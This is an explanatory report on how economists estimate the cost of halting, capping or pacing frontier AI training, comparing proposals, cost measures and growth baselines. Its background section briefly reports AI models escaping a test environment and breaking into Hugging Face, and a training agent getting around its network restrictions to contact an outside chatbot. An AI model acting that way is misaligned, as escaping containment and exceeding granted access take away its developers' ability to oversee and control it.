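# Estimating the economic cost of restricting frontier AI training: methods, assumptions and disputed figures

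## What would be restricted, and what counts as a cost

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems devote a large part of their computing capacity to developing better ones. Campaigners, researchers and, in 2026, the heads of several of those companies have proposed to halt, cap or slow that work. The economic cost of such a restriction is the economic gain from more capable systems that would be delayed or lost. Published estimates range from hundreds of billions of dollars to many trillions, partly because people assume different activities would stop and choose different quantities to add up, often without saying so.

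### Training, inference and deployment

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. Frontier training uses very large amounts of computing to produce models more capable than any that exist. It usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data, and continues with stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. Deployment means putting the finished model into service, and inference means running it to do work for users.

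Training and inference (running a trained model) both need computing capacity, known as compute, and can largely use the same chips. A developer that trains less can therefore serve more customers. One of the main disputes about cost is how far this would make up for the models that are not trained.

Slowing frontier development also differs from slowing adoption. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models. That is one executive's impression, but it shows why "restricting AI" is too vague a description for a cost estimate.

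### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Late that month more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

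On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he called on developers to make their models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety.

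Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call for slower AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. President Trump and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman both rejected the plan. Trump said that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and the spokesman spoke of "fearmongering", according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

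OpenAI paused frontier training eight days after the essay. On 20 September, an AI agent in training that was supposed to be offline got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference in which those models use tools, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted that ChatGPT and the interface through which other companies buy access to OpenAI's models kept running. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October.

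An eleven-day pause at one company reveals little about the economy. OpenAI later cited the competitive cost of the pause as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But a competitive cost to OpenAI is mostly a gain to its rivals, so we can infer little from it about what the country lost, and nothing about what would happen if every developer stopped at once.

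### The proposed restrictions

The bluntest proposal is a temporary halt to capability gains. In one version, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government forbid companies to improve their most capable models, including those used only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any spare capacity idle. Companies could still earn revenue from existing models and make them cheaper to run, and they might stockpile training data to use after the halt, so economic activity would not stop. The group regards the halt as a stopgap.

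A cap on training compute limits the size of each training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Existing models, including those of that size, could stay in use, but developers could not train replacements at the same scale. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, and it might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial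 markets.

Amodei proposes milder restrictions. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposed conditions and delays include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successor, as Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A stricter rule from AI Futures Project would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to assist AI research. Under both rules, companies could keep training models and selling the resulting products. The rules would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so their cost depends heavily on how fast that loop would otherwise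 have run.

Other slow-pace proposals tie each advance to evidence of safety. AI Futures Project would eventually let outside assessors hold each company below a maximum level of risk. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. A rule of this kind would cost almost nothing if the safeguards arrive on time, but would become a permanent halt if they never do. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "superintelligent" AI would make the limit permanent from the start (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

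Another approach is to ration compute rather than capability. AI Futures Project suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they mostly publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by other firms' AI, since a developer could otherwise disguise training as work for customers. Under this rule, sales continue and may grow, while AI progress slows but does not stop.

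In an article carried by Mint in 2026, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, all at Berkeley, propose a "hardwired pause" that would end the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, some with the weights of an approved model built into the circuits, and the older chips would go out of service as the new ones arrived. They argue that this is enforceable because so few firms can supply the machinery. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the advanced lithography machines, and a single German firm supplies the mirrors. They think the pause could last a decade or more.

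Of all the proposals, this one is the most deliberate about keeping the economic benefits of inference. Chips built for one model already exist but sell poorly, because a better model soon makes them obsolete; a pause would remove that drawback. One cost is that a chip with fixed weights cannot switch to a better model later. Another, which the authors warn about, is that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. A monopolist that charges high prices for inference would shrink the benefit the scheme is meant to protect. The authors would allow some training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

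A data-centre moratorium does almost the opposite of a training cap. In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centres in the United States until national safeguards protect workers, consumers and the environment. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Existing centres would keep operating, and a ban on construction would not stop companies from using them for frontier training. It would restrict building work and the growth of total capacity, including capacity for inference. An estimate of a moratorium's cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a training cap, and vice versa.

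Where a restriction applies matters as much as how it is designed. When one country acts alone, some of the restricted activity may move to places or developers the restriction doesn't cover, which economists call leakage. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. AI Futures Project is more hopeful about acting alone, arguing that Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal.

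### What counts as a cost

A cost figure is the difference between two paths for the economy, one with the restriction and one without it, only one of which happens. The baseline is the path the economy is assumed to follow without the restriction. Gross cost is the output, revenue or spending lost in the restricted activity, before any offsets. Net cost is gross cost minus what the released resources (engineers, chips, electricity) produce elsewhere, and minus the harms avoided.

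Output here usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put American GDP at about $31 trillion for 2025. This report uses that figure to convert between dollars and percentages, so 1% of US GDP is $310 billion. GDP in late 2026 is a few percent higher, but that difference is small compared with the disagreements between cost estimates, which can be tenfold or more.

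In an invented example, a restriction holds back AI services for three years, after which the economy returns to its baseline. The services would have added $100 billion a year to US output. Customers would have paid the developers $20 billion a year for them, of which $5 billion would have been profit. The engineers and equipment freed by the restriction produce $30 billion a year of other things. The restriction also prevents $40 billion a year of damage that the output figures leave out, such as losses from cyberattacks. Users lose $10 billion a year of benefits that have no price, such as time saved with free services.

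| Measure | What it counts | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output | Gross output lost in a single year | $100 billion, about 0.3% of GDP |
| Cumulative output | The yearly losses added together | $300 billion |
| Present value | The same losses as one sum today, with later years discounted at 5% a year | $272 billion |
| Company revenue | Sales that the developers lose | $20 billion a year, $60 billion in all |
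| Market value | Fall in the value of the developers' shares, if investors expect three years of lost profit | $14 billion |
| Welfare | Everything people value, priced or not, after offsets | $40 billion a year, $120 billion in all |

All six figures describe the same event, and each is correct. The gross cost is $100 billion a year. Subtracting $30 billion for the freed resources and $40 billion for the damage avoided gives a net cost of $30 billion. The welfare figure is the net cost with the $10 billion of unpriced benefits added back. The headlines "AI pause would cost $300 billion" and "AI pause would cost $30 billion a year" could both come from this example.

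Revenue understates the loss here because customers would have gained far more from the services than they paid for them. Adding the $20 billion to the $100 billion would be double counting, because the $100 billion already includes whatever the developers contribute to output.

Market value is the easiest of the six to misread because it depends on what investors expect in future years. If they decided that the restriction would never end, a loss of $5 billion in profit every year would be worth $100 billion today at the same 5% rate, seven times the figure in the table, even if nothing else changed. Share prices can also rise when training is delayed. Gupta noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced that it would put off training its next model. One company's shares on one day prove little, but a rise could make sense. Mikhailov argued to PYMNTS that training costs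 billions and that developers make more money by selling what they already have.

Market value is also a stock, while GDP is a flow. NDTV put the rise in the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at nearly $33 trillion since late 2022. That is close to a year of US GDP, but only by coincidence. Market value is what investors will pay today for claims on decades of future profits, some of them earned abroad, while GDP is what the country produces in a year.

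Welfare is the only one of the six that can change sign because of harms avoided. If the restriction in the example prevented $90 billion of damage a year instead of $40 billion, the welfare loss of $40 billion a year would become a gain of $10 billion, and the other five rows of the table would not change.

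## The baseline: how much output AI would add without a restriction

The output AI would have added without a restriction sets a ceiling on the restriction's gross cost. If AI would have added 1% to US output in 2030, a halt, cap or delay could remove at most that 1%, or about $310 billion, in that year. The actual loss should usually be smaller, because existing models would still produce part of the gain. A clumsy restriction might also set off a slump in investment, but that would be a separate cost of disruption, on top of the cost of missing AI.

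*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Several economists at the lower end use the same short multiplication with different numbers.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. The paper treats the economy as a list of tasks and estimates how much cheaper AI will make them over ten years. It then multiplies four numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

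| Step | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could speed up greatly ("exposed" tasks) | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 0.7% |

The exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated what share of the work that machines could do would be cheap enough to automate. They studied computer vision, so applying their figure to language models is questionable. The 27% is an average from early experiments with call-centre staff and with writing tasks. The 57% is labour's share of a task's cost, and it is included because AI saves labour.

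A TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year, and by the end of the decade it would be worth about $220 billion a year. Early versions of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* put the ten-year gain at 0.71%, while the abstract of the working-paper version gives no more than 0.66%. Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and check, whereas much of the remaining work depends on context, as in diagnosing a patient. Allowing for that difference brings the gain below 0.53%.

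Output should rise by more than TFP, because a more productive economy attracts more investment. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two economists in Cunningham's collection, use a multiplier of about 1.5. With that multiplier, Acemoglu's 0.71% TFP gain would raise output by roughly 1.1% of GDP, or $330 billion a year.

Because the four numbers are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the result by the same proportion. Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, so they expect nearly as much growth in one year as Acemoglu expects in ten. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps the 23% but uses a larger exposed share, about 40% of GDP, and assumes the savings will grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. It estimates a gain of 1.5%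 of GDP by 2035.

### Hulten's theorem and large gains

Multiplying shares by savings works because of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Take an economy with efficient, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by that improvement times the activity's weight in the economy:

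change in TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × (its proportional gain in productivity)

When the improvement is small, the responses of firms and customers to the lower price add almost nothing to the total, so the formula leaves them out. This makes it a first-order approximation.

A large improvement changes the cost shares used as weights. Suppose a law firm spends 10% of its costs on document review and needs one review per case. An AI system that makes review a hundred times as productive can raise the firm's output by about 11% at most, since the other 90% of the costs remain. The formula multiplies the cost share by the logarithm of the productivity gain, which gives 0.10 × ln 100 = 0.46, or a 58% rise. That is too high here, but the formula gives too low a figure when customers can easily switch to whatever has become cheaper, because spending on it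 then grows.

The formula also leaves out anything new. A drug that nobody has invented yet has no weight, because nobody spends money on it. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay, makes the related complaint that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but omits the most important channels.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) solved their model both exactly and with the approximation. In their middle scenario, the approximation gives a TFP gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. With the inputs of their most extreme scenario, the approximation gives about 15.5% and the exact solution gives 13.4%. These errors are small compared with the disagreement over which inputs to use.

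The approximation causes a larger error in a much higher estimate built on Acemoglu's formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of thirteen language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute from their basic pay, mainly because they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected that trend five years ahead, to the midpoint of the ten-year period, and estimated that workers with AI would then be 175% more productive than those without it. Putting this into Acemoglu's formula, and dropping the 23% on the grounds that AI is cheap compared with professional wages, gives 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57, or about 20% over ten years.

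That is 28 times Acemoglu's result. Dropping the 23% accounts for a factor of 4.3, and replacing 27% with 175% accounts for 6.5. Whether the number means a rise in productivity or a fall in cost matters little at 27% but a great deal at 175%, because no cost can fall by more than 100%. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive does the task at 64% lower cost. Merali's inputs would give a gain of about 12% if these tasks kept the same share of total spending, or about 10% with the weaker substitution between tasks that Korinek and colleagues assume. Both figures are still more than ten times Acemoglu's.

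The experimental gains may also not carry over to whole jobs. The tasks took between 20 and 60 minutes, and the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on those that required several steps with other software. However, Merali gave participants only a plain chatbot, so the result understates what current AI agents can do.

### An early attempt: "No Summer Harvest"

People applied this kind of arithmetic to a pause well before Acemoglu's paper. In the spring of 2023, Cleo Nardo's *AI Summer Harvest* promoted stopping the training of more advanced models while society enjoyed the benefits of existing ones. *No Summer Harvest*, a forum post from that April, replied that this would never happen because the next model would be worth too much. The post, whose writer disclaimed any expertise in economics, gives two separate estimates of what one new model would add to US output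 in a single year.

One estimate assumes that the model makes the service industries 3% more productive. Services were 77.6% of GDP, which the post put at $21 trillion, so the gain is about $500 billion. The other estimate starts from the exposure study that Acemoglu later used, in which about 19% of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. If half of those workers adopt the model, and each doubles their productivity on half of their activities, about a tenth of the workforce produces 50% more. That adds 5% to GDP, or about $1 trillion. The author kept the lower figure.

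The 3% is an unsupported guess, though the author meant it to be cautious. The 5% is more interesting because it assumes AI affects nearly the same share of work as in Acemoglu's calculation. A tenth of workers times half of their activities is 5% of all work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. The results differ almost entirely because the post assumes a 100% gain per task, while Acemoglu's calculation uses about 15% (27% of the 57% that goes on labour).

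Even the 50% gain in output per worker is generous. Someone who does half of the job in half the usual time saves a quarter of the working day. If the two halves of the job must increase together, as when a consultant must meet a client for every report, the freed time raises output by only a third, and the total gain falls from 5% to 3.3% of GDP. The author did call the assumption about doubling output "very strong".

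Both estimates also assume immediate adoption, but firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology. Both estimates attribute the whole gain to the next model, which is plainly wrong for the 5% figure because the exposure study rated what language models of that time could do. A pause on training would have left those models in service, so the estimate mostly measures the gains from existing models that Nardo wanted to keep.

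The post also left out the cost of running the model. A commenter pointed out that inference for a search engine would cost far more than training. The author first thought this would not change the conclusion, but later conceded that the claim of billions in profit was either too hard to judge or, more likely, "just completely incorrect". That concession was about developers' profits, not the gain to the economy. The lower estimate is about 2.3% of GDP, or $720 billion in an economy of 2025's size.

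### The middle estimates

Several forecasts put the gain near 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Goldman Sachs published the best known in 2023. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that about two-thirds of current jobs are exposed to AI to some degree and that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. This would raise productivity by 15% over roughly ten years, a gain they valued at about $4.5 trillion a year in 2024 dollars. The ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI. They observed that earlier productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses were using the technology.

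Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used an even simpler calculation to estimate that AI would add 18% to output over ten years. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, then multiplied the two. The 30% is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but their estimate differs from his because they apply the gain to all cognitive work without considering how much of it is worth automating.

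These estimates show less of a consensus than they seem to, because they are not all independent. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also used 1.5 points a year, but they took the number from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors. They added a model of how gains in one industry spread to others and encourage investment, and in that model GDP is almost 30% higher after ten years.

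Economists at the OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add only 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, even though they assumed cost savings of 30% per task. Slow adoption explains part of the gap. An effect described by the economist William Baumol explains another part. When some industries become much more productive and others, such as health care, do not, the slow industries take up a growing share of spending and hold back average productivity growth.

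### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built a model in which users can vary these assumptions one at a time. They ran three scenarios up to the start of 2030 and compared each with a path without AI on which GDP grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
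| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the modest scenario, TFP gains by 2030 match what Acemoglu expects after ten years, and are worth about $500 billion a year. Some evidence suggests that the economy was ahead of Acemoglu's schedule by 2026. Korinek and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models and government surveys of firms to estimate that AI's reach in the middle of that year was 14% of work and its use was a tenth of that. Given their range of gains per task, TFP would already be 0.25% to 0.4% higher, which is a third to a half of Acemoglu's ten-year total. The share of use is a rough judgement, though, because the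 surveys count the firms that use AI but don't measure how much of their work they do with it.

The extreme scenario raises GDP far more than TFP because machines take over 90% of the work done with AI, and machines need capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been. It is doubtful that investors could supply that much so quickly. Korinek and colleagues adapted their assumption about the supply of capital from a model by economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which people save more when returns are higher. When they assumed that the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain fell from 32% to 21%. When they assumed that investors would supply any amount at an unchanged return, it rose to 43%.

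So scarce capital alone would shrink the extreme result by a third and leave it very large. The assumption about adoption is more demanding, because people would have to go from using AI on 10% of the work it can do to 60% in three and a half years, while the amount of such work more than triples.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. Anyone who uses the extreme scenario as the baseline for a cost estimate therefore has to argue separately that it is likely. The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median respondent's answers implied a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but the implied gains for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3% to 19%.

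### Forecasts in which AI automates research

The forecasts so far mainly describe a level effect, in which AI makes the economy larger but growth eventually returns to its old rate. The highest forecasts add a growth effect, in which AI speeds up growth permanently or at least for a long time.

Everyone can use an idea at once, so long-run growth depends on the flow of new ideas. Until now, that has depended on the number of human researchers. If AI systems could do the research instead, the argument goes, the number of researchers would grow with the supply of chips. Their discoveries would make the economy richer and AI better, allowing still more research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) illustrates this with growth of 2% in the first year, 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth.

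Growth can also rise sharply without much help from research if machines replace human labour almost everywhere. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled full automation within twenty years and got growth of about 18% a year. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30%. Acemoglu's 0.71% is a ten-year total while Korinek's 18% is an annual rate, so the 25-fold gap that AI Frontiers reports between them is too small. Added annual growth differs by more than 200-fold.

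The main objection to runaway research is that some steps may be hard to automate. AI might quickly propose many drugs, but people would still have to run the clinical trials. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research and development, cites a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones in which the steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit the whole process. Theory alone doesn't settle whether bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth, because the study also cites a 2026 model in which it can occur despite them if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

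Faster research contributes almost nothing to the extra output in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. In their model, new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so a lasting 1% increase in research raises the stock by only about 0.35%, over decades. In the extreme scenario, AI makes the research budget about a third larger by 2030 but the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger. They call this a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, the result suggests that automated research matters much more for the cost of a restriction lasting decades than for output in the next few years.

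### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, gives some idea of how much weight to put on these possibilities. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants forecast the US growth they expected, then the growth they would expect if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

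| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, as expected | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–49, as expected | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Official and private forecasts for the same years are typically around 2%. If AI explains the whole difference, the economists expect it to add about half a percentage point a year. This inference is loose because nobody in the survey forecast an economy without AI. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance. Those probabilities are out of date, since the survey closed before the events of summer 2026 that led to calls for a slowdown. The forecasts for the rapid case are less out of date because they already assume very capable AI.

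Even an extra half point or point of growth compounds into a large difference in output. Economists forecast a GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 in the rapid case, against $43.7 trillion on the path they expect. There is also wide uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid case, the middle 80% of the distribution for growth to 2030 ran from 1.2% to 6.4%.

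In their written explanations, economists mostly pointed to slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that several doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others noted that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that people might leave the workforce in large numbers.

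The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can replace most labour, because no such economy has existed. The time it takes to build things is a better argument, at least for the next few years and especially for 2030.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey and ended up with 121, only two of them from their group of especially prominent economists. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region changed little, but they could not adjust for willingness to spend eight hours on a survey. Their most useful finding for cost estimates is that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Two people who agree on which models a restriction would block can therefore still disagree widely about the cost.

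### The baselines in dollars

The table below converts five baselines into extra US output in 2030, in an economy of 2025's size. Where the source gives a yearly rate, the calculation applies it for four years, from 2026 to 2029. This overstates the Goldman Sachs baseline, whose ten years start only after widespread adoption. Acemoglu's figure includes the multiplier of 1.5 for extra investment. The table omits the forecasts of 18% and 30% growth because they depend on a degree of automation that the forecasters don't expect until well after 2030.

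| Baseline | Assumption | Gain in GDP by 2030 | Extra output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2% | 2.0% | $610 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points of productivity growth a year | 6.0% | $1.9 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% of human work | 8.3% | $2.6 trillion |
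| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of human work | 32.4% | $10 trillion |

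## How much of the gain needs new training

A halt to training leaves existing models running, so part of the baseline gain would arrive anyway. Training dependence is the share of AI's future economic gain that needs models nobody has trained yet. The gross loss in any year is then a product of three numbers:

gross loss = baseline gain in that year × training dependence × share of progress that the restriction really stops

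The last number is 100% for a worldwide halt that everyone obeys. It is lower if some developers are exempt, cheat or work in countries outside the agreement. The table applies the formula to 2030, using the size of the 2025 economy and a restriction that starts in 2027. The percentages are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gain | $130 billion (Acemoglu) | $1.9 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | $10 trillion (Korinek and colleagues, extreme) |
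| Training dependence | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of progress stopped | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Gross loss in 2030 | $3 billion | $475 billion | $8 trillion |

The highest loss estimate is about 2,500 times the lowest. The baseline accounts for a factor of 77, training dependence for a factor of 8, and the share of progress stopped for a factor of 4. Estimates that use the Goldman Sachs baseline could still range from $48 billion to $1.5 trillion.

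The baseline gain and its dependence on new training tend to rise together. Acemoglu's calculation starts from what the language models of 2023 could do, so hardly any of the gain it estimates needs new training. The extreme scenario depends on AI that can do far more work than existing models. It therefore makes little sense to pair a low baseline with a high dependence on new training, or the reverse.

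### What a freeze would leave in place

Many people argue about the cost of a pause without specifying what people could still do during it. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) defines a freeze precisely enough to calculate its effects, and asks how much it would lower the growth of GDP and AI capabilities over one year, five years and longer.

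In this freeze, the weights of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra models become public, or a public model catches up with them within a year. Developers may still fine-tune the models, which means adjusting the weights of a finished model for a particular use. Guthmann suggests that each team could spend about a hundredth of the original training compute on this every year. Everyone may also keep improving:

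- harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions
- APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use the model
- company structures and workflows
- the efficiency of data centres, for example through caching, which stores results so that a computer need not work them out again.

With public weights, this freeze would cost the economy less than most actual proposals would. Any company with suitable chips could sell access to the models, and competition would hold the price near the cost of running them.

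The fine-tuning allowance is harder to judge. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a hundredth of the training compute is about 4 × 10^22 operations, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require approval for a run that large. But training methods also improve, and *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a team with a hundredth of the original compute could train an equally good model from scratch after a little over four years, and a better one after that.

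Guthmann's list omits research into training methods. This research would probably slow during a freeze, because researchers find better methods largely through many small trial runs. Even so, a freeze would likely stop a smaller share of progress over time, unless it also covered research.

Some forms of "pacing" would stop very little. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only where that research passes a threshold of severe risk. IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster than today. If so, the last number in the formula is close to zero, and so is the gross loss.

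### How much of today's capability is unused

The argument that little of the gain depends on new training rests on how little most organisations use the models they can already buy. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on US productivity also appears small so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

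Survey estimates of AI use vary widely depending on whether firms or workers are asked. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026). About 41% of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. The share of working time spent using AI is much lower, at just under 6%, according to research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco cited in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. The same research puts AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points.

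Executives report even smaller effects. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89% said AI had not changed labour productivity at their firms over the previous three years (Business Standard, *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*). The average reported gain was 0.29%. They expected 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. These expectations may be too high, because *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at US firms lag behind those that executives perceive. But the survey ended in January 2026, so it missed that year's more capable models.

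The effect of a freeze depends partly on why use is low. Firms may be slow to reorganise, or workers slow to learn, in which case the gains from existing models are still to come and a freeze would not prevent them. But if people avoid AI because it makes too many mistakes in their work, existing models have less spare capability than they appear to, and these people are waiting for better models that a freeze would block.

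The best evidence for the first explanation comes from comparing workers who do the same tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in a national survey of American workers that people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. Even for the tasks where AI is most popular, such as preparing research reports, only about 60% use it, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. If a model is good enough for one analyst's reports, it is probably good enough for many of the analyst's colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because those who gain most from AI may have adopted it first. The second explanation fits better in some fields. For example, health workers have used AI for diagnosis less than experts predicted, possibly because they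 don't trust the results.

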